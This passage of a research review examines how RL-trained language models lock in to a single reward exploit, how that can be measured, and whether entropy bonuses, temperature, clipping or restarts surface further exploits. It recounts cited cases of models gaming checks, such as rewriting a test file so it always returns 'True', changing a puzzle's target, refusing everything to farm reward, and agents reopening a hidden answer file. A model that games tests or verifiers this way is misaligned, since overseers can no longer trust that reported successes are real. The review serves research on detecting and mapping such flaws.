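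Suppose every response involves six independent choices between two options, and an exploit needs the less likely option each time. If that option has a probability of 0.4, the exploit appears in $0.4^6$, or 0.4%, of responses, which is about once per step. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the exploit appears in one response in a million, and a run of 300 steps will probably never produce it. The entropy of each choice falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats. In a 500-token response, these six drops lower average token entropy by only 0.004 nats, too little to notice on a graph that starts at 0.25.

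The policy may still be capable of the exploit. In the fine-tuning experiment, a measure of the variety of solutions stayed above 84% of its reference level even as entropy collapsed, and the paper concludes that correct solutions had become less frequent rather than impossible. But further training may not bring the rare responses back quickly. Petrenko and colleagues trained policies on mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the opposite order. Both times, the policy whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task much less well than policies that had kept their entropy. A policy that has settled on one exploit could likewise be a poor starting point for finding another.

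## Measuring lock-in in runs that exploit their reward

To measure lock-in, researchers have to identify a run's exploits, sort them into types and count each type, because token entropy does not show how many exploits a policy still uses. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Countdown-Code* for two models that learned to cheat at an arithmetic puzzle.

### Two ways to cheat at Countdown

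In each puzzle, the model gets a few numbers and a target. It must reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using every number exactly once. The file `solution.py` holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` holds the code that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can edit either.

The *proxy reward* is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. The *true reward* is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. The researchers trained with the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for evaluation. Any response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is an exploit, so nobody has to judge whether a response cheated.

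Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned most of the models on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. About 1.2% of them cheated, although nobody had asked o4-mini to. Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in over 96% of its responses. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the model's cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

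They then sorted the exploits of this 7B model and of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without fine-tuning. The last four columns give shares of each model's exploits, and one response can count in more than one column.

| Model | Temperature | Responses that cheat | Test file edited | Check removed | Target changed | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuned first | 0 | 96.3% | 100% | 99.97% | 0% | 0% |
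| 7B, fine-tuned first | 1 | 85.0% | 99.96% | 99.96% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 3B, reinforcement learning only | 0 | 60.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.80% |
| 3B, reinforcement learning only | 1 | 60.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.54% |

In one puzzle, the models had to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 7B model left the expression empty and rewrote the check so that it always returned "True". The 3B model tried three sums, the last of which came to 175, and then changed the target to 175.

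At temperature 0 the policy always picks its most likely next token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its full distribution. Sampling at temperature 1 lowered the 7B model's cheating rate from 96.3% to 85.0%, but 99.96% of its exploits were still edits to the test file. Khalifa and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the 7B model had collapsed onto one exploit, and the 3B model's steady rate as a sign of more varied output. The counts don't support that contrast, because the 3B model changed the target in all its exploits at both temperatures.

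Both exploits earn the same proxy reward when they work, but they may differ in reliability. A check that always returns "True" passes whatever the expression is, while changing the target works only if the model calculates the new value correctly. The 3B model may have settled on the less reliable exploit because it rarely or never tried the other one. The table describes only the trained models, so it can't confirm this.

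Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning examples made the 7B model more likely to cheat and also taught it which exploit to use. This is plausible, since o4-mini's own cheating included rewriting the check. But the 7B and 3B models differ in size as well as in fine-tuning, and the researchers updated all the weights of the 3B model but only a small set of added weights in the 7B model. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the 3B model on data with 5%, 10% or 20% cheating examples, and it again learned to cheat. Sorting the exploits from that experiment by type would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size.

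### The effective number of exploits

A single number can summarise how a run's exploits divide into types. If $q_k$ is the share of exploiting responses that use type $k$, the *effective number of exploits* is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big).$$

The effective number of exploits is the exponential of the entropy over exploit types. Ecologists use the same measure to count species. It equals 1 if every exploit is of one type, and it equals the number of types if all are equally common. In the running example, A starts out four times as common as B, which gives 1.65 effective exploits. By the time A reaches 98% of samples on the exact softmax path, the effective number has fallen to 1.06.

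The effective number is about 1.004 for the 7B model at temperature 1, with 99.96% of exploits in the test file and 0.04% in the problem definition. The 3B model's effective number depends on the categories. It is exactly 1 if all changes to the problem definition count as one type, and about 1.31 if changing only the target and changing both the target and the numbers count as separate types. Researchers therefore need to set the categories before comparing runs.

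Token entropy would barely change even if a policy lost all variety in its exploits. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 exploits. If a policy used all 14 equally often, the choice of exploit would account for only $\ln 14$, or 2.6 nats, of the entropy of a whole response. In a 500-token response, going from 14 exploits to one would lower the average token entropy by about 0.005 nats if nothing else changed.

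Some work on mathematics already reports entropy over final answers as well as token entropy. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) estimates answer entropy from 32 responses to each question. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), one trained policy had lower answer entropy on one benchmark than on another (1.64 against 4.88) but higher token entropy (0.087 against 0.065). The same calculation works for exploits, with exploit types in place of final answers.

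d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use a related measure for correct solutions. It is the probability that two randomly chosen correct responses to a prompt use different solutions, $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. Applied to the 7B model's exploits, pooled over all prompts, it gives 0.0008, or one differing pair in about 1,250.

They prefer this to counting the distinct solutions in a fixed number of samples, because that count rises whenever the policy succeeds more often. Counting distinct exploits has the same problem. Suppose a policy exploits its judge in 1% of responses, using exploit A half the time and exploit B the other half. A hundred samples then contain 0.8 distinct exploits on average. If training raises the rate to 90%, with A making up 95% of exploits, the average rises to nearly 2. The policy then appears to have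 discovered more exploits, even though the effective number has fallen from 2 to 1.2.

### Narrowing in other kinds of training

Few studies of reward hacking count exploit types in this way, but several describe policies whose responses became much more alike. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward looked only at the risk label and whether the reply contained a refusal phrase:

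| Kind of question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

With the training mix of 415 harmless and 234 risky questions, a policy that ignores the image gets an average reward of +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. When the mix also includes 260 ambiguous questions, refusing everything averages +0.72 and answering everything averages roughly zero. A policy that could tell harmless questions from risky ones would get about 2.04 on the first mix, so the refusal template mainly benefits a policy that reads images poorly. In the 2-billion-parameter model, adding ambiguous questions to training and evaluation raised the share of exploits from 42.6% to 48.1%, as judged by a much larger model.

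A stress test in the same study gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. The worst runs collapsed almost completely onto a template. But this reward has a single best response by design, so the result is little evidence of how a policy chooses between exploits with similar rewards.

Image generators can lose variety in a similar way. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model FLUX against a model of human preferences that overrates smooth, glossy pictures. With a method called Flow-GRPO, the average reward rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while a measure of how many artistic styles the model could produce fell from 0.179 to 0.044. The trained model drew nearly identical faces even when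 the prompts asked for different people. It also followed prompts less accurately, with its score falling from 0.663 to 0.517. When they added a second scorer, which rates how well an image matches its prompt, the style measure fell only to 0.133.

The paper calls this *preference mode collapse* and classes it as reward hacking. But counting styles doesn't measure how many exploits a model uses, because a model could draw in a dozen styles with the same exploit, such as making every image glossy, or keep to one style while exploiting several of the scorer's biases.

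Measures of wording have a similar weakness. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) examined saved checkpoints from a small pipeline with policies about the size of GPT-2. It compared replies to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints and counted reward hacking whenever the reward rose while the main judge's score fell. Under PPO with no KL penalty, this happened in 37 of 256 comparisons. One reply about tax software went from naming TurboTax to inventing "UberTax" and "LyftTax", and its reward rose.

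Abahana also recorded how varied the words in each reply were and how repetitive it was, then used these and other features to predict hacking at the next checkpoint. In the fitted model, replies with more varied words were more likely to become exploits and repetitive ones were less likely, but replies with more varied word pairs were also less likely. Abahana warns against treating these associations as causal, but they suggest that a check for repetitive text would have missed many exploits in this pipeline. The study didn't sort exploits by type. Small changes in judge scores may also be noise, and ignoring changes below 0.2 points reduced the number of hacking cases from 127 to 86.

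Policies also narrow when they aren't exploiting their reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on problems with several correct solutions, using three algorithms in five domains. Correct responses became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations. In one case, the number of Python problems (out of 128) that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22. A program had checked every solution, so this narrowing was among correct answers.

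### Agents that repeat an exploit without training

A model can also keep using one exploit because its earlier uses of that exploit remain in its context, the text available to it as it writes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents text games and access to files, some of which offered a way to cheat. In one experiment, the agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games kept in their context. A hidden file held the answer, and the software recorded whenever an agent opened it.

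Three models each played 20 such series. They often needed several games to find the file, but after opening it once, they almost always opened it again. The models' weights did not change between games. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the context now contained the file's location and a record of its usefulness. Two other models never cheated in this set-up. The hidden file was the only planted exploit, so the experiment can't show a preference for one exploit over another.

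Clearing the context separates this effect from lock-in caused by training, because a policy that has learned an exploit would still use it, while an agent that only remembered it would have to find it again. In Countdown-Code, every response is a single attempt at a separate puzzle, so the 7B model's repeated edits to the test file come from its weights. When agents train on long tasks, both effects can occur in the same run. Ten exploits in one series of games are then closer to one observation than ten, so counting only the first exploit in each series avoids overstating the evidence.

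### What a log needs to contain

To show lock-in, a training log must record which responses were exploits and what type each one was. In Countdown-Code, comparing the returned files with the originals is enough. When a judge grades free text, researchers need a second, more reliable check of the answers. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes measuring entropy only over responses that the verifier accepts, so that a variety of wrong answers doesn't count as useful exploration. If the policy is exploiting the verifier itself, however, that measure would count exploits as valid solutions.

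The list of types also needs a category for unanticipated exploits. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and found that the models cheated by hard-coding answers instead of overriding the tests. But the language model that labelled the cheating checked only for hard-coded answers, so it had no category for overriding the tests.

A type that is missing from a small sample may still be common enough to spread. If all $n$ exploits in a sample are of one type, another type could make up as much as $3/n$ of exploits, at 95% confidence. With 200 exploits, that is 1.5%. An evaluation the size of Lyu and colleagues' could therefore miss a type that appears about four times in each training step of 256 responses, even if every response in the evaluation were an exploit. Labelling all 2,560 training responses from ten steps would lower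 the limit to about 0.12%, if all of them were exploits.

The log should keep prompts and runs separate. If a policy uses one exploit on algebra and another on geometry, the effective number pooled across prompts is 2, although the two exploits never compete within a group. Pooling responses from three runs that each lock in to a different exploit would also make the runs look diverse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

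Lock-in also requires that other exploits would still earn a reward. If they would not, the run may have settled on one exploit because the scorer had only one loophole. Researchers can check this by scoring stored or handwritten examples of other exploits at the end of the run. Continuing the run shows whether a rarer exploit later takes over. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) extended its runs on easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change in the rate of hacking. Logging the type of each exploit would show whether the mix was equally stable.

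A rising reward and falling entropy can't replace these records. Cui and colleagues saw both on tasks they had chosen to avoid reward hacking, where accuracy on new problems also improved. Even if a second check shows that the extra reward comes from exploits, the two curves don't show how many types of exploit remain. In some over-optimised runs, entropy rises instead. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that an idealised policy's entropy over strategies rises before it falls, as in the running example, if and only if higher-reward strategies tend to start out rarer.

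## What entropy bonuses, temperature and clipping do to exploits

A policy that has settled on one exploit has almost stopped sampling the others, so an obvious remedy is to make its samples more varied. Developers usually try to do this by rewarding the policy for uncertainty (an entropy bonus), raising the sampling temperature, or changing the clipping rules that limit each update. All three can raise token entropy, but that doesn't guarantee that the policy will sample a second exploit.

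### Paying the policy to be uncertain

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the objective, where $\alpha$ sets its weight. The KL penalty already contains a bonus of this kind:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

The first term pays the policy for being uncertain. The second pays it for writing text that the reference policy finds likely. If the objective keeps only the first, with weight $\alpha$, the algebra that gave the KL-penalised optimum now gives

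$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

The reference policy has dropped out, so only the reward decides how likely a response is. With both a KL penalty and a bonus, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\, e^{r/(\alpha+\beta)}$. In the running example, treating each kind of response as a single text, the three objectives give:

| Objective | Ordinary answers | Exploit A | Exploit B |
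|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| KL penalty and entropy bonus, both 0.05 | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| Entropy bonus alone, $\alpha = 0.05$ | under 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

Adding the entropy bonus to a KL penalty brings the frequencies of A and B closer together. Using the bonus alone leaves B more than seven times as common as A, because A's higher starting frequency no longer raises its share.

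Real exploits can be worded in many ways, and an entropy bonus favours the kind of response with the most wordings. In the middle row of the table, a kind with $n$ equally likely wordings would gain an extra factor of $\sqrt{n}$. An exploit made of random characters would gain a very large factor, and entropy would rise without a second exploit appearing. MARA has a similar bias because it gives equal shares to individual texts rather than to kinds of response.

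The same counting explains why a bonus alone doesn't keep a policy near sensible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $e^{1082}$ possible 100-token responses. Suppose $e^{100}$ of them are sensible and score 1, while the rest are gibberish and score 0. The optimum favours the sensible ones only if $1/\alpha$ exceeds 982, so $\alpha$ must be about 0.001 or less. But at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 between two exploits makes one $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, unless the weaker one has vastly more wordings. A bonus weak enough to keep out gibberish is therefore too weak to keep both exploits. Real training starts from sensible text and stops long before the optimum, but the bonus still moves the policy towards it.

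### Bonuses in runs against a reward model

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They trained three open Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model scored the summaries during training, and GPT-4o-mini later compared them with reference summaries. Longer responses have more total entropy, so they divided the bonus by response length so that it would not reward padding.

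At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three models quickly became over-optimised, whatever the size of the bonus. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed with all six bonus sizes, and none of its runs beat the model it started from. With a KL penalty, the same model trained stably at $10^{-6}$.

The entropy bonus doesn't explain the stable runs either. At the lower learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The entropy term shrank over time in stable runs and grew in over-optimised ones, the opposite of what one would expect if high entropy protected against reward hacking.

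Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of a reference policy. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus grows whenever a response becomes less likely. In their runs with a bonus, the KL divergence between successive policies kept growing. Tightening the clipping range to as little as $10^{-4}$ did not prevent this in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

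They also reversed the sign, so that the policy lost reward for being uncertain. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at a coefficient of $10^{-6}$, which suggests that the bonus was partly responsible for it there. It did not help the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where small coefficients stalled learning and larger ones again led to over-optimisation. They ran each setting with only one random seed, so the middle-sized model may have been the least stable by chance. They also did not sort the bad summaries by type, so rising entropy could mean that a policy was using several exploits or that it was using one in increasingly loose wording.

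### Choosing the size of the bonus

Many reasoning runs add the entropy bonus to the loss at each token instead of to the reward. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried five fixed coefficients for the bonus in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and automatically checked mathematics problems. With the four largest, from 0.0005 to 0.01, entropy eventually shot up and the model broke down. With the smallest, 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. In another test, with a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

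He et al. therefore let the bonus coefficient vary. It rises by 0.005 after each step in which entropy is below a target of 0.2 and falls by the same amount when entropy is above it. The bonus applies only when entropy is at or below the target. In a run with four updates per batch, this prevented entropy collapse and improved accuracy, but entropy remained unstable. They suspect that the bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the entropy at one position can reach 11.9, so a policy near 0.2 could earn a much larger bonus by writing nonsense.

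### Two methods that report less reward hacking

Two other papers link their methods to entropy regularisation and report good results against reward hacking. Both methods also keep the policy near known text, which may explain why they did better than an entropy bonus alone.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines *energy loss* as how much the total size of a model's internal activations shrinks in its final layer. Energy loss rose during ordinary PPO training and was especially high in responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking. The paper's method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response's energy loss differs from that of the model before reinforcement learning.

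Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, GPT-4 flagged far fewer responses as reward hacking when the models were trained with EPPO. GPT-4 checked the responses for common hacking behaviours, such as excessive redundancy and caution, and its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. In GPT-4's comparisons on a set of general instructions, the EPPO version of Llama3-8B won 51% of the time against the version trained with a KL penalty, lost 20% and tied the rest.

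The link to entropy is weaker than the paper suggests. Miao and colleagues prove that energy loss enters an upper bound on output entropy. Below a certain threshold, limiting energy loss raises that bound, but the policy's entropy can still be far below it. Like a KL penalty, and unlike a plain entropy bonus, the penalty also compares the policy with its starting point. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Çağatan and Akgün.

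Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, use a weighted entropy,

$$H_w(\pi) = -\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y),$$

with each response's weight $w(y)$ set to one over its length. Their method, POWER, trains on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected responses, and the version called POWER-DL also adjusts unreliable preference labels during training. Starting from a base version of Llama-3-8B, POWER-DL won 31.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, against 18.5% for the standard method DPO.

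The POWER paper uses "reward hacking" to describe training that makes a poor response much too likely, which may happen when the response appears only once in the data and wins that comparison by luck. This is narrower than fooling a judge. The paper proves that POWER avoids the problem in a three-response example, but the proof requires a second term that trains the policy directly on preferred responses. SimPO, a related method that Çağatan and Akgün derive from the entropy objective, lacks that term and fails in the same example. The experiments also can't show whether weighted entropy would help the policy find new exploits, because the policy learns from stored responses rather than its own.

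### Sampling at a higher temperature

Temperature $T$ changes the probability of each token before the policy draws one:

$$\pi_T(a) = \frac{\pi(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b \pi(b)^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling temperature during training affects which responses the judge scores, and therefore which ones the update can reinforce, but after training it affects only which responses a tester sees.

A single choice between two outcomes might decide whether a response uses an alternative exploit. If the policy picks the exploit once in 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 increases that share to $(10^{-4})^{2/3}$, or about 0.2%, and raising it to 2 increases the share to about 1%. At 0.6, the policy would pick the exploit about once in 4.6 million samples.

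Raising the temperature may therefore recover lost exploits, but it affects every token, including those that have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose that at each position a policy puts nearly all its probability on one suitable token and spreads 0.001% evenly over 1,000 unsuitable ones. At temperature 1, 99.5% of 500-token responses contain no unsuitable tokens. At 1.5, each unsuitable token becomes several hundred times more likely, and only 10% of responses contain none. The table combines the two effects.

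| Temperature | Responses that choose the exploit | Responses with no unsuitable token | Clean exploit samples per 256 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99.5% | 0.03 |
| 1.3 | 0.08% | 70% | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1% | practically none | practically none |

In this example, a modest increase in temperature to 1.3 yields about six times as many clean samples, but raising it further loses most of that gain. One odd token doesn't always ruin a response, but every later token is conditioned on it, so errors can build up. The best temperature depends on the policy and the response length.

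High temperatures disrupt short exploits much less. A lone "{" has no long text to corrupt, so a temperature of 2 could make it far more common while rarely spoiling it. A judge that accepts gibberish would also still accept garbled responses. High temperatures therefore favour exploits that are short or that still work when garbled, and may miss one that needs a long, plausible false proof.

Exposure roughly indicates whether the increase would matter in training. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no exploit took hold from an exposure below 1.92. With 256 responses per step and a judge that always accepts it, the exploit at one in 10,000 has an exposure of 0.03 at temperature 1, 0.55 at 1.5 and 2.5 at 2. Only the last would exceed 1.92, and only if the exploit were short enough to survive. The comparison is loose because Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy and did not test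 temperature in this way.

Sampling a finished policy at a higher temperature takes less compute than retraining it, so testers can reasonably try this first, but it can only find exploits that the policy can still produce after training. The 7-billion-parameter policy in Countdown-Code still edited the test file in 99.96% of its exploits at temperature 1. If testers see no other exploit at 1.3, the policy's likely responses may not contain one, or the exploit they want may need several unlikely choices in a row.

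### Temperature and group size in training

He and colleagues compared training temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6 on mathematics problems, using an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model. They evaluated both policies at 0.6. The policy trained at 0.6 started with lower entropy, learned more slowly and eventually stalled. The one trained at 1.0 reached a higher final accuracy, even though both runs used the adaptive entropy bonus. This is evidence against sampling at a low temperature during training, but the comparison did not include temperatures above 1.0.

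In other runs, they varied the number of responses per prompt (4, 8 or 16) and the number of prompts per step (16, 32 or 64). Neither affected entropy much, and no run collapsed, because each run made only one update per batch. Accuracy improved with more responses per prompt and with more prompts per step.

These larger samples help find exploits more than a flat entropy curve suggests. Going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt makes exploit B appear four times as often and, unlike raising the temperature, doesn't corrupt any responses. But exploit A also appears four times as often, so B is less likely to disappear by chance but no more likely to overtake A.

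### Letting rare tokens grow faster

*Clip-Higher* lets a rewarded token's probability grow more in one batch. It raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 20% to 28%, and leaves the lower limit at 20%. If an exploit depends on a single token with a probability of 0.01%, that token needs at least 26 rewarded batches to reach 1% under the 20% limit, and at least 19 under the 28% limit. Clip-Higher therefore speeds up only exploits that the policy already samples.

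The best limit varies between set-ups. In a run with four updates per batch, He and colleagues found that limits of 25% and 26.5% prevented entropy collapse and improved accuracy. At 28%, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve. Jin and colleagues had used 28% without trouble.

*Clip-Cov* and *KL-Cov*, both from Cui and colleagues, act on individual tokens. For each sampled token, the training code multiplies how far its log-probability is above the average by how far its advantage is above the average. Under the covariance law, updates on tokens with large positive products lower entropy the most. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of high-product tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-product tokens but penalizes moving their probabilities away from those of the policy that sampled them.

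Tokens have a large positive product when they are likely and have a high advantage, or unlikely and have a low advantage. The first group includes the stock phrases of an exploit that is already common, and the second includes the unusual words of a rarer exploit that the judge has just rejected. In principle, both methods should therefore slow the leading exploit and protect the alternatives. When a rare exploit is newly rewarded, its unlikely tokens have high advantages, so their product is negative and they receive the full update.

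If Clip-Cov leaves out 0.02% of the tokens in 256 responses of 500 tokens each, it skips about 26 of 128,000. That can be enough to change the entropy curve, since a few outliers account for much of the change in entropy. Whether it also saves an exploit depends on whether those outliers include the tokens that distinguish one exploit from another.

### One practitioner's five attempts

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes trying these controls one after another while training Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The reward combined answer correctness with measures of how well the model had searched.

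| Version | Control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 | Large entropy bonus | Rose until the output was incoherent |
| 3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Did not settle |
| 4 | Clip-Higher | Fell later than in version 1 |
| 5 | Clip-Cov with Clip-Higher | Settled at about 0.73, then drifted down to 0.64 |

Verma argues that a fixed bonus can't work for long because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training. A coefficient that balances this pressure at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. This fits with He and colleagues' trouble with fixed coefficients. However, the book gives conflicting accounts of version 3, describing a return to collapse in one place and a slower explosion in another.

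Version 5 was the only one with a stable range, but Clip-Cov may not be the only reason. Alongside Clip-Cov, one of the book's summaries lists a new reward for good search behaviour, given only when the answer was correct. The accuracy figures are also uncertain. At step 750, the model correctly answered 66.7% of about 36 questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. Two later evaluations with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

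The book also describes reward hacking, including a run in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. The fix was to change the reward so that search behaviour earned reward only when the answer was correct. None of the five entropy curves shows whether exploration would have uncovered a second way to earn the original reward.

### When entropy rises too far

Preventing collapse can lead to the opposite problem, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call *entropy explosion* in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with DAPO, which includes Clip-Higher. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy levelled off.

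They then looked at which tokens the policy was uncertain about. At step 20, these included varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". The policy had more entropy than before but seemed to be reasoning more uniformly. Word counts are only an indirect measure of reasoning, but this is the clearest evidence in these studies that more token entropy can come with less variety.

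Lowering the upper clipping limit did not solve the problem. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition exam, accuracy was 32.3% with a limit of 20% and peaked at 40.6% with 26%, but it still levelled off late in training. Most of the rise in entropy came from responses with negative advantages. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the baseline. For a judge that accepts or rejects, their method works as follows, with the threshold they used in one illustration:

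- If the judge accepts at most 60% of a group, the baseline is 0. Accepted responses have a positive advantage and rejected ones have none.
- If it accepts more than 60%, the baseline is 1. Rejected responses have a negative advantage and accepted ones have none.

With a well-chosen threshold, about 80% of responses had no advantage at all. Entropy stayed stable and accuracy kept improving for longer.

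Wu and colleagues did not study exploits, but the log-ratio equation from earlier in this report suggests what would happen to two exploits that the judge accepts equally often. On hard prompts, only accepted responses count, and more of them use the more common exploit, so its lead grows. Once the judge accepts most responses in a group, only rejected responses count. More of these also use the more common exploit, so its lead should shrink. The rarer exploit would benefit only if it still appeared in the samples by then.

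### Accuracy, win rates and missing counts

He and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Verma mostly report entropy and accuracy on problems with known answers. Çağatan and Akgün report win rates, as do Rashidinejad and Tian. Miao and colleagues come closest to measuring exploits because they flag individual responses as hacks, but they don't report how many kinds of hack each policy used. Their method also aims to suppress hacking, so it succeeds when fewer responses are flagged, which would be a failure for someone trying to map a judge's flaws.

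The entropy figures can't show whether a run found a second exploit, because a second exploit would barely change token entropy. To compare an entropy bonus, a higher temperature and a new clipping rule as ways of finding flaws, researchers would have to run each against the same frozen judge, with the same number of samples, and sort the exploits by type, which none of these studies did.

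## Finding further exploits by restarting and by blocking known ones

If a tester suspects that a judge has more flaws than one run revealed, they can also train again. Four ways of doing this address different causes of lock-in.

| Procedure | What it changes | Cause of lock-in it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed, same starting policy | Which responses the run happens to sample | Chance |
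| Different starting policy | How common each exploit is at the start | Starting frequency |
| Earlier checkpoint with stronger exploration | How many alternatives the policy still samples | Falling entropy |
| Restart without reward for known exploits | Which responses earn a reward | The objective, and the leader's head start |

Changing the starting policy can change which exploit a run finds first, even if the judge stays the same. Lyu and colleagues planted exploits at different rates in three starting policies, and training these against one judge led to at least two different first exploits. But a tester who knows an exploit well enough to plant it can show it to the judge directly. Finding unknown exploits this way requires a starting model that happens to have different habits.

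*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast GPU code, gives an informal example. An early, smaller model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. The researchers switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, to prevent this. On tasks that required merging several operations, the new model merged only the simple ones and left the compute-heavy one to the standard library.

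### How many restarts it takes

Suppose an exploit wins a fraction $w$ of runs from a given starting policy. The chance of seeing it win at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-w)^n$, so a 95% chance requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-w)}.$$

| Share of runs the exploit wins | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a run in which an exploit took over needed about 2.7 hours on one GPU. At that speed, 59 runs would take about 160 hours, and 299 runs would take about 800 hours.

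By the same formula, an exploit that doesn't appear in 20 runs could still have a winning rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

New seeds are therefore practical mainly for finding exploits that are nearly tied. By the earlier estimate from the scatter in onset times, 9 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the less exposed of two exploits come first at least once if their exposures differ by 30%, but it would take 32 runs if they differ twofold. With a fourfold difference, like A's head start over B in the running example, the less exposed exploit would come first in under 1% of runs. If the starting policy practically never produces an exploit, no realistic number of seeds will reveal it.

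### Twenty seeds against ten blocked runs

The clearest comparison between restarting with new seeds and blocking known exploits comes from a hockey video game, not a language model. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of Electronic Arts' NHL 26 by training an agent to play a forward alone against it, using the same controls as a human player. The agent earned a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and taking promising shots.

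They first trained 20 agents with different random seeds and therefore different initial network weights. Nine agents learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and eleven learned a backhand shot from the right. No agent settled on anything else, even though the training algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, maximises entropy along with reward. By the formula above, up to 14% of such runs could still settle on some other strategy.

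Their method, RAID, trains agents one after another and withholds reward for strategies that earlier agents have already found:

1. Train a new agent until it scores on 90% of its attempts or stops improving for 50,000 steps.
2. Take its best checkpoint and let it play until it has scored 100 goals.
3. Record the most common shot type and the average shot position, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10% of attempts.
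4. Train the next agent from scratch, with no reward for goals that are too similar to any recorded strategy.

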